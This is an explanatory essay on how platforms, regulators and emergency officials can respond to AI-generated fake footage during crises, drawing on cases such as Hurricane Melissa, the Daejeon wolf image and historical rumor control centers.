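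For creators X pays, the deterrent depends on how much they have to lose. A 90-day suspension costs a creator who earns $400 a month about $1,200. If X catches one undisclosed AI-generated clip in three, posting one costs that creator $400 on average, so it is still profitable if the clip earns more than that. The rule should restrain people with a steady income from the platform, but someone who opens or steals an account just to post such a clip risks almost nothing. X could strengthen the rule by holding all earnings from posts about a crisis for a few weeks and paying only for those that survive scrutiny. Honest reporters would still be paid, though later than usual.

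### A crisis mode

A platform could reserve the stronger measures for a temporary "crisis mode", in which it would recommend fewer unverified clips, add prompts, assign more people to notes and display official information prominently. The drawbacks would then last only as long as the crisis. But true early reports also look like unverified clips, so the platform could recommend fewer of them when people need them most.

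A crisis mode that favored official sources would have pushed users' correct early reports of a tsunami down the feed after the Chile earthquake. But slowing the spread of the accusation against Sunil Tripathi for one night after the Boston bombing would have spared his grieving family a great deal of pain, and the public would have lost nothing.

What separates these cases is how much people gain from hearing a report early if it is true. Let p be the chance that a report is true, B the benefit of spreading it promptly if it is true, and H the harm of spreading it if it is false. Slowing it does more good than harm when (1 − p) × H is larger than p × B, which is the same as:

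p < H ÷ (H + B)

A true tsunami warning can save lives, while a false one may send people up a hill for an anxious hour. If the benefit is nine times the harm, a platform should slow the warning only when the chance that it is true is below 10%. The public gains little from hearing an accusation against a named person tonight instead of tomorrow, and an innocent person may suffer badly. If the harm is four times the benefit, the platform should slow the accusation unless it is at least 80% likely to be true. These ratios are invented, and a false warning can also kill people if it sends them into danger. But a platform can apply the rule without knowing whether a clip is genuine, as long as it can judge roughly what people will do with it.

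The van clip is both a warning to parents to get their children away and an accusation that the police attacked a crowd. A platform could label the clip and leave it visible to people nearby and to anyone who searches for it, but stop recommending it to viewers in other countries who have no use for the warning. Distant viewers made up much of the audience for the fakes about France and Iran, so this might prevent many of the views with little harm to people at the scene.

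Somebody also has to decide when a crisis begins. A government that can switch on a crisis mode can use it to hide footage of its own police, and the port city's riot began with a death in custody. It would be safer for the platform to decide, using criteria it has published in advance. The mode would end after a day or two, and the platform would publish a record of which kinds of posts it slowed. Researchers could then check how many of those posts turned out to be true. Until a platform publishes such figures, nobody can say how often a crisis mode would hold back genuine warnings.

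### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's main rule on generated content has only just taken full effect. Article 50 of its AI Act contains two separate duties:

- Providers must mark what their systems generate in a form that software can read.
- Those who use a system to make a deepfake must visibly disclose that it is artificial.

Both duties began to apply on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, gave systems already on the market until December 2 to meet the marking duty. The delay provision mentions only that duty, not visible disclosure. The December deadline has passed, so all generators on the EU market must now mark their output, with exceptions such as tools that only assist with standard editing.

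A provider that fails to do so risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement is at an early stage. According to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), Poland's AI office became the first national enforcement body to start work, on October 28, and common technical standards for the marks are unfinished. For now, companies can follow a voluntary code, which generally asks providers for several layers of marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

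The Commission's guidelines, as quoted by Rijsbosch and colleagues, define deepfakes to include people and events that "can plausibly exist", so an invented police officer counts as well as an imitation of the real chief. But the Act exempts individuals acting in a purely personal capacity. The resident who animates a photograph of the van and posts it may therefore have no legal duty to disclose anything, although the company that runs the model must mark the file.

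A different law, the Digital Services Act, applies to platforms. It requires those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks to society, and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do so. Platforms are expected to use these labels, but the law does not strictly require them. The Commission's election guidelines recommend that labels stay on content when people reshare it. In the September test, most platforms failed to keep the labels on files that left the site.

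The same law has two provisions for crises. Under Article 36, if a board of national regulators recommends it, the Commission can require very large platforms to examine how they contribute to a serious threat and to take proportionate steps against it, initially for up to three months. The platforms choose the steps. The threat must affect public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it, so a riot in one city would be unlikely to qualify. The procedure also requires a formal decision after the recommendation, so it can't help in the first hour. Article 48 provides for voluntary protocols, for example to display official information prominently. These could be ready when a crisis starts if platforms and authorities have drawn them up beforehand.

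China places a more direct duty on platforms. Its labeling measures, in force since September 2025, cover services that distribute content as well as those that generate it. A distributor must check a file's metadata for an AI mark and add a visible notice if it finds one. If there is no mark but the user says the content is AI-generated, the notice must say it may be AI-generated. If the platform finds signs of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI. Ten of the 19 models in the TokenRhythm study already attach metadata in the Chinese national format. The three grades of notice are a useful idea for a crisis because they let a platform warn viewers early without claiming certainty. But a government could also use the "suspected" label to cast doubt on genuine footage.

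## What emergency services and officials can do

The police in the port city control much of the information people are missing, such as what the street cameras recorded and how many people the ambulances picked up. Under Allport and Postman's law, publishing it lowers ambiguity, and therefore rumor, even while the van clip, which the police can't recall or restrict, keeps circulating. Shibutani's theory also supports publishing it, provided people trust the source.

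### Rumor clinics, centers and web pages

During the Second World War, American newspapers ran "rumor clinics", which were columns that printed a rumor and then refuted it. The clearest figures from that period concern Roosevelt's broadcast about Pearl Harbor, so they provide little evidence about the columns. A column also risks spreading the rumor, since some readers first encounter it there.

In the 1960s, at least 97 cities opened rumor control centers in response to riots, according to CityLab (2015). Residents called to report a rumor, and an operator checked it with the police and other officials. Detroit's center opened in March 1968, about eight months after a riot in which 43 people died. In *Det(riot)ers*, Pimentel (2020) reconstructs the center's work from the city's archives. Staff logged each call, looked into it and phoned the caller back. If someone predicted a riot, staff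 read out a prepared statement that began, "There are no facts to substantiate this statement as anything but a rumor."

Detroit's call records show that people used the center far more during a crisis. In late March it received about 40 calls a day, and most of the rumors callers reported were speculation about future violence. On April 7, three days after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr., it received 1,399 calls, and callers mainly wanted to know what was happening. A strike had also closed the city's two largest newspapers, which probably increased demand. By 1974 the center was receiving three to five calls a week.

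The centers mostly failed to reach the people closest to the unrest. CityLab reports that callers were mainly white suburbanites, while Black residents relied on neighbors, family and friends. The sociologist Gary Alan Fine pointed out that people who distrust the government won't call its hotline, and people at the scene have less need of it. Detroit sent evening and weekend calls to police detectives, which probably discouraged distrustful residents further.

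Some calls to the rumor control centers cleared up false alarms. In one case Time describes, a reported gang with clubs on a Seattle street corner turned out to be a junior baseball team waiting for a bus. But KUOW's *Seattle officials feared these rumors would start race riots* (2018) criticizes the city for fighting rumors instead of the racism behind the riots. Call counts measure only how much people used the centers, so they can't establish whether the centers prevented any violence.

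The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) later put rumor control online, with pages for storms such as Hurricanes Florence and Michael in 2018. Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications*, calls such pages a good start and recommends turning them into signed material that people can share. Without sharing, a web page, like a hotline, reaches only people who look for it.

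### Hurricane Melissa

Jamaica's government began warning about misinformation while Melissa was still a tropical storm. At a briefing on October 24, 2025, the minister Matthew Samuda said it was already circulating. *Minister Samuda Cautions Against Tropical Storm Misinformation* (2025) reports that he named the agencies and pages to rely on and said the weather service had received extra support to get information out on time.

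By October 27, Hurricane Melissa was a Category 5 storm approaching Jamaica. AFP's *AI-generated fakes proliferate as Hurricane Melissa nears Jamaica* (2025) describes dozens of fake videos, most with the watermark of OpenAI's Sora. Some exaggerated the danger by showing severe floods and sharks. Others showed Jamaicans partying or jet-skiing, which could lead viewers to underestimate the storm. In one, an old man yelled that he would not "move for a little breeze", and a commenter prayed for "grandpa's home and mango tree".

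That day several ministers held a joint briefing to give what they called correct information. The information minister, Dana Morris Dixon, said she was seeing many fake videos in her WhatsApp groups and urged people to listen to official channels. TikTok appeared to remove more than two dozen videos after AFP reported them. *Phony AI videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media* (Chan and Sobhan, 2025) reports that two days later, clips of sharks in a hotel pool and a wrecked Kingston airport were among videos with millions of views.

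The ministers were right to speak before the storm and to appear together, but view counts don't show whether a jet-skiing video led anyone to stay home or a briefing led anyone to leave. Advice to use official channels also works only if people can recognize them. CARICOM IMPACS, the Caribbean's regional security agency, warned in *Hurricane Melissa cyber security threats* (2025) of more than 28 web domains that imitated Jamaica's relief portal.

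### When responders act on a fake

Fakes can also mislead responders. The best-documented case from 2026 involved a still image. On April 8, a young wolf named Neukgu dug out of a zoo in Daejeon, South Korea, and a picture of him on a city street began to spread. The Independent's *Search for escaped wolf in South Korea enters fourth day* (2026) reports that the fire department consulted zoo staff and then passed the picture to reporters and the city government. The city sent a public alert that the wolf was in an urban area. Parents rushed to collect their children from a nearby primary school, which closed the next day. On April 10, the fire department announced that the picture was probably AI-generated and asked people to delete it.

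Police later arrested a man who admitted distributing the image "just for fun", according to AFP's *South Korea arrests man for spreading AI-generated image of escaped wolf* (2026). Police claimed that the image had delayed the capture by as many as nine days. The wolf was free for only nine days, so a delay that long would mean that searchers would otherwise have caught it almost immediately. The claim also leaves out the rain, the fog and more than 100 other false reports. A thermal camera had detected the wolf in the hills near the zoo the night after the image appeared, so the image had not drawn the whole search into the city.

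After the mistake, the fire authorities planned to send teams only once veterinarians and experts had confirmed a sighting. That avoids wasted trips but could delay the response to a true report, like the tip about a sighting in a park that finally led to the wolf.

British railway staff handled a similar problem better in December 2025. After a small earthquake, a picture that was probably AI-generated appeared to show major damage to a bridge in Lancaster. *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (1News, 2025) reports that Network Rail stopped trains for about an hour and a half while staff inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services. *Railways* (Hendy, 2025), the transport minister's answer to a parliamentary question, explains that staff take precautions while checking the report against driver reports, cameras and structural sensors. Daejeon could likewise have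 searched the street while telling residents that the picture was unconfirmed.

Generated video has already diverted an officer in a minor incident. *Lake Worth Man Arrested After Using AI-Generated Deepfake Video* (2026) reports that on March 24, 2026, a man in Florida showed a sheriff's deputy a three-second clip of people getting into the deputy's patrol car. The deputy went outside and found the car undisturbed, and store cameras showed nobody entering it, according to True Crime News' *Man arrested for creating deepfake video to prank cop* (2026). Investigators concluded that the clip was AI-generated. Dispatchers face the same problem by telephone. *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hoaxers now use synthetic voices and sound effects.

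### Answering a rumor that few have seen

A public denial can introduce a rumor to people who would not otherwise have heard it, but waiting can let it spread unopposed. The better choice depends on how likely the rumor is to spread.

Suppose 1,000 of a city's 100,000 residents have seen a false clip, and that:

- If the police deny it publicly now, everyone hears of it and 5% remain suspicious, or 5,000 people.
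- If they stay silent and it fades, 40% of those who saw it believe it, or 400 people.
- If they stay silent and it spreads to everyone, a late correction leaves 20% suspicious, or 20,000 people.

Suppose a false rumor leaves 400 people suspicious if it fades and 20,000 if it spreads, while answering it leaves 5,000 suspicious. If the agency says nothing and the chance of the rumor spreading is q, an average of 400(1 − q) + 20,000q people will be suspicious, which exceeds 5,000 when q is above about 23%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an agency may sensibly answer a rumor that will probably fade.

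Starbird designed the ten conditions for rumor partly to help responders estimate how likely a rumor is to spread, though the estimate is still a judgment. A clip with vivid evidence, posted amid high uncertainty and distrust, deserves an answer sooner than its view count alone would justify, especially if a large account has shared it.

The police can also do something between staying silent and making a citywide announcement. They can reply beneath the post, contact the neighborhood group where it is circulating, and prepare a public statement in case it spreads. If many people are repeating the claim but few have seen the clip, the police can address the claim without mentioning the clip. A rumor that could send people into danger needs an answer even if few people have seen it.

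### Saying what is still unknown

A quick denial can leave something out, as in the case of a fire alarm at Bellaire High School in Texas. The alarm went off just after nine on a November morning in 2025, and the principal told parents there was smoke in the athletic wing. An AI-generated picture of the school on fire then spread, and parents called the police and the school district, according to Lodhia (2025), in *AI-generated photo of fake fire at Bellaire High School, prompts panic*.

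At 9:49 the police posted that there was "NO fire" and that all students and staff were safe. Gizmodo's *AI photo of fake fire causes panic at Texas high school* reports that the fire department separately said the heating and cooling system had produced some smoke. The police answered quickly and told parents what they most needed to know. But a parent who had read the principal's message could have wondered why the police didn't mention the smoke. One statement could have covered the fake picture, the real smoke and its cause.

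While the cause is still unknown, officials should separate what they have confirmed from what they are checking, tell people what to do in the meantime, and give the time of the next update. Rumors can multiply in a long gap between official messages, as they did during the campus lockdown, so the update should appear on time even if there is little to add. Beaty recommends announcing the end of a danger as deliberately as its beginning, which would also have helped parents in Daejeon.

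These rules also apply to videos made without AI. Deccan Chronicle's *Fake Flood Video Leads to Panic in Bhupalpally District* reports that an old clip from elsewhere convinced Indian villagers that a reservoir had burst, and many began packing to leave. Officials sent engineers, who confirmed that the embankments were intact. An inspection tells frightened people if the danger is real, regardless of whether the clip is old, generated or genuine.

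### Releasing genuine footage early

The port city police may have street camera footage of the corner from 9:30 to 9:50. If it shows no van moving, releasing it would counter the rumor better than a denial, because it gives people another account of those minutes. In the experiments with fake confessions and the invented hit-and-run witness, the false videos kept much of their influence when people received only a warning.

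Releasing a recording early has risks, though. It may show an injured person whose family doesn't yet know. Witnesses who watch it may later confuse it with what they saw themselves, which could damage an investigation or a trial. A short extract can mislead as badly as a fake if it ends ten seconds before the important moment. A police force that releases only favorable footage will lead people to distrust whatever it publishes.

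Viewers may doubt the recording anyway. OECD's *YouTuber Arrested for Spreading AI-Generated Fake Police Bodycam Videos and Pornography* (2026) describes fake South Korean police footage that drew more than 30 million views. Beaty proposes that agencies attach signed provenance data to the images they publish, but a signature from the police can't reassure someone who thinks the police are lying. It would help more to give the complete original to an independent inspector or several news organizations before publishing a copy with faces blurred. If the police can't release the footage, they should explain why and say who else has seen it.

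### Warning people beforehand

Officials can warn about common fakes before a crisis begins. At the start of the 2026 wildfire season, the British Columbia Wildfire Service showed a generated image beside a real one and told people to look again at anything that "feels a little too perfect", according to CJDC-TV's *Be wary of AI-generated wildfire images, B.C. officials warn* (2026). Such warnings are useful even for professionals. BIV's *'Stumbled right into it': AI images trick wildfire expert during crisis* reports that the head of a company with crews on a fire posted generated images of it by mistake.

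A vague warning about generated video may lead people to reject genuine footage, because real wildfires can look spectacular too. The Weather Network's *Fake AI storm images overwhelm feeds, burying real Hurricane Melissa updates* reports that, during the hurricane, some people doubted a real video from the US Air Force's "Hurricane Hunters", who fly into storms to measure them.

Suppose 1,000 genuine clips and 100 generated ones circulate during a riot. A warning raises the share of generated clips that people reject from 60% to 75%, and the share of genuine clips they reject from 23% to 35%. People then reject 15 more generated clips and 120 more genuine ones. A test that used only generated clips would make this warning look like a success, so tests of warnings need to include both kinds.

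Officials can warn people about fakes without casting much doubt on genuine material by describing a flaw that only the fakes have. In September 2026, Lead Stories warned about AI-generated weather alerts that list a state's main cities and urge readers to stay safe but never give a date for the storm. A real alert has to say when the storm is coming, so this advice gives people little reason to doubt one.

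Before a riot, the police could explain that an unnamed person in uniform does not prove a video comes from an official source, and that old footage often reappears with a new caption. They could also ask witnesses to keep their original files and tell them where to send copies. This treats people with cameras as possible sources, as Starbird recommends, instead of as suspects. Witnesses to police violence will need somewhere else to send their footage.

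### A claimed cover-up, hour by hour

Suppose that at 11 p.m. on Friday, the whispering officer appears in a new video and says that commanders have deleted the recordings from the cell where the man died. An AI model generated him, but nobody at the police station knows this yet.

Beaty notes that viral posts can receive half their engagement in under two hours. If this video gets half of its remaining views every two hours, it will have 11% of its total views by 11:20, 50% by 1:00 and 98% by ten the next morning. The police can therefore reach the most viewers by responding early, although they will have the least information then.

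At 11:20 p.m., the video has 30,000 views and people are still in the street, so the police should answer. The press officer doesn't call the video fake or deny that recordings were deleted, because a real officer could be using a generated face and nobody has checked the recordings. She writes: "We have seen a video claiming that officers deleted custody recordings. We do not know who the speaker is or whether the claim is true. We have asked the independent inspector to secure the recordings tonight. We will post again at midnight." She doesn't ask the public to identify the speaker, because that could put a genuine whistleblower at risk.

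At midnight, the inspector's staff are on their way. The speaker's face doesn't match anyone in the personnel files, but that proves little if the face is a disguise. The police post a short update anyway and promise another at one o'clock.

**1:00 a.m.** A model provider has matched the video to its records, confirming that its software made the clip. The inspector has found the cell recordings, but a camera in the corridor has an eleven-minute gap. The police should publish both findings, although some commanders want to hold back the second: "An AI tool made the video, and we have no evidence that the speaker is an officer. The cell recordings exist, but a corridor camera has an eleven-minute gap that we cannot yet explain. The inspector now has the equipment."

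Mentioning the gap will start new rumors at a dangerous hour, but the inspector and several technicians already know about it. If the gap became public after the police had said only that the video was fake, the invented officer would seem to have told the truth. The police say their next update will come at ten unless something changes sooner, so that silence overnight doesn't look like concealment.

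By 10:00 a.m. on Saturday, engineers have found that a power fault restarted the corridor camera and two others. The inspector publishes the fault log, and the dead man's family and two local reporters watch the cell recording. The police repeat that the speaker in the video was generated and link to the inspector's findings. Few people are still watching the video, and many who saw it on Friday may remain suspicious, but the public now has an explanation for the gap in the corridor footage as well as a denial.

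If the engineers had found that someone had deleted the eleven minutes, the statements from 11:20 and 1:00 would still have been accurate, but the press officer's first draft would have been disastrous.

### Whether officials should be the ones to answer

A police force would deny a cover-up whether or not one had happened, so its denial gives the public very little information. Officials also spread false reports, as in Daejeon, and some call genuine footage fake. Beaty notes that government channels in recent conflicts have posted AI-generated misinformation, sometimes deliberately.

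Emergency services and officials can also cause harm by acting on a rumor. In April 2015, after the funeral of Freddie Gray, a rumor of a "purge", a surge of lawlessness against the police, spread among Baltimore students. Dozens of officers in riot gear met 75 to 100 students at a shopping mall that was also their transportation hub, and students began throwing bottles and rocks. CityLab concludes that the police response seems to have escalated the violence.

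In 1968, Celes King III and Luther Fuller, two activists from the civil rights organization NAACP, founded a rumor control center in Los Angeles that was run by and for the Black community and independent of the city. Its volunteers went to crime scenes and protests to find out what had happened. King considered it very effective, though as a founder he was not a neutral judge. He said it closed in 1973 partly because the media were hiring more Black people.

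On November 10, 2025, UNESCO, Jamaica's broadcasting regulator and a university journalism school helped launch Truth Yard, a fact-checking service with a team in Kingston. It monitors social media and broadcasts, checks claims with experts and public agencies, and passes the results to journalists. The service started only after Hurricane Melissa had passed, and it is only partly independent, since the regulator helped found it and it relies on public agencies for some of its facts.

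Local groups and reporters can be more credible than the police, but they can't inspect a cell recording or count hospital admissions without access. They can also share the crowd's assumptions. Official statements are still useful when other people have reason to repeat them, as users did when the Australian police denied the Lakemba raids.

In the port city, the police should therefore give their evidence to people who can contradict them in public, and let those people publish first when the police are accused. The city needs to agree beforehand which reporters, community groups and inspectors will get access to the recordings, and how quickly, because there will be no time to negotiate during a crisis.
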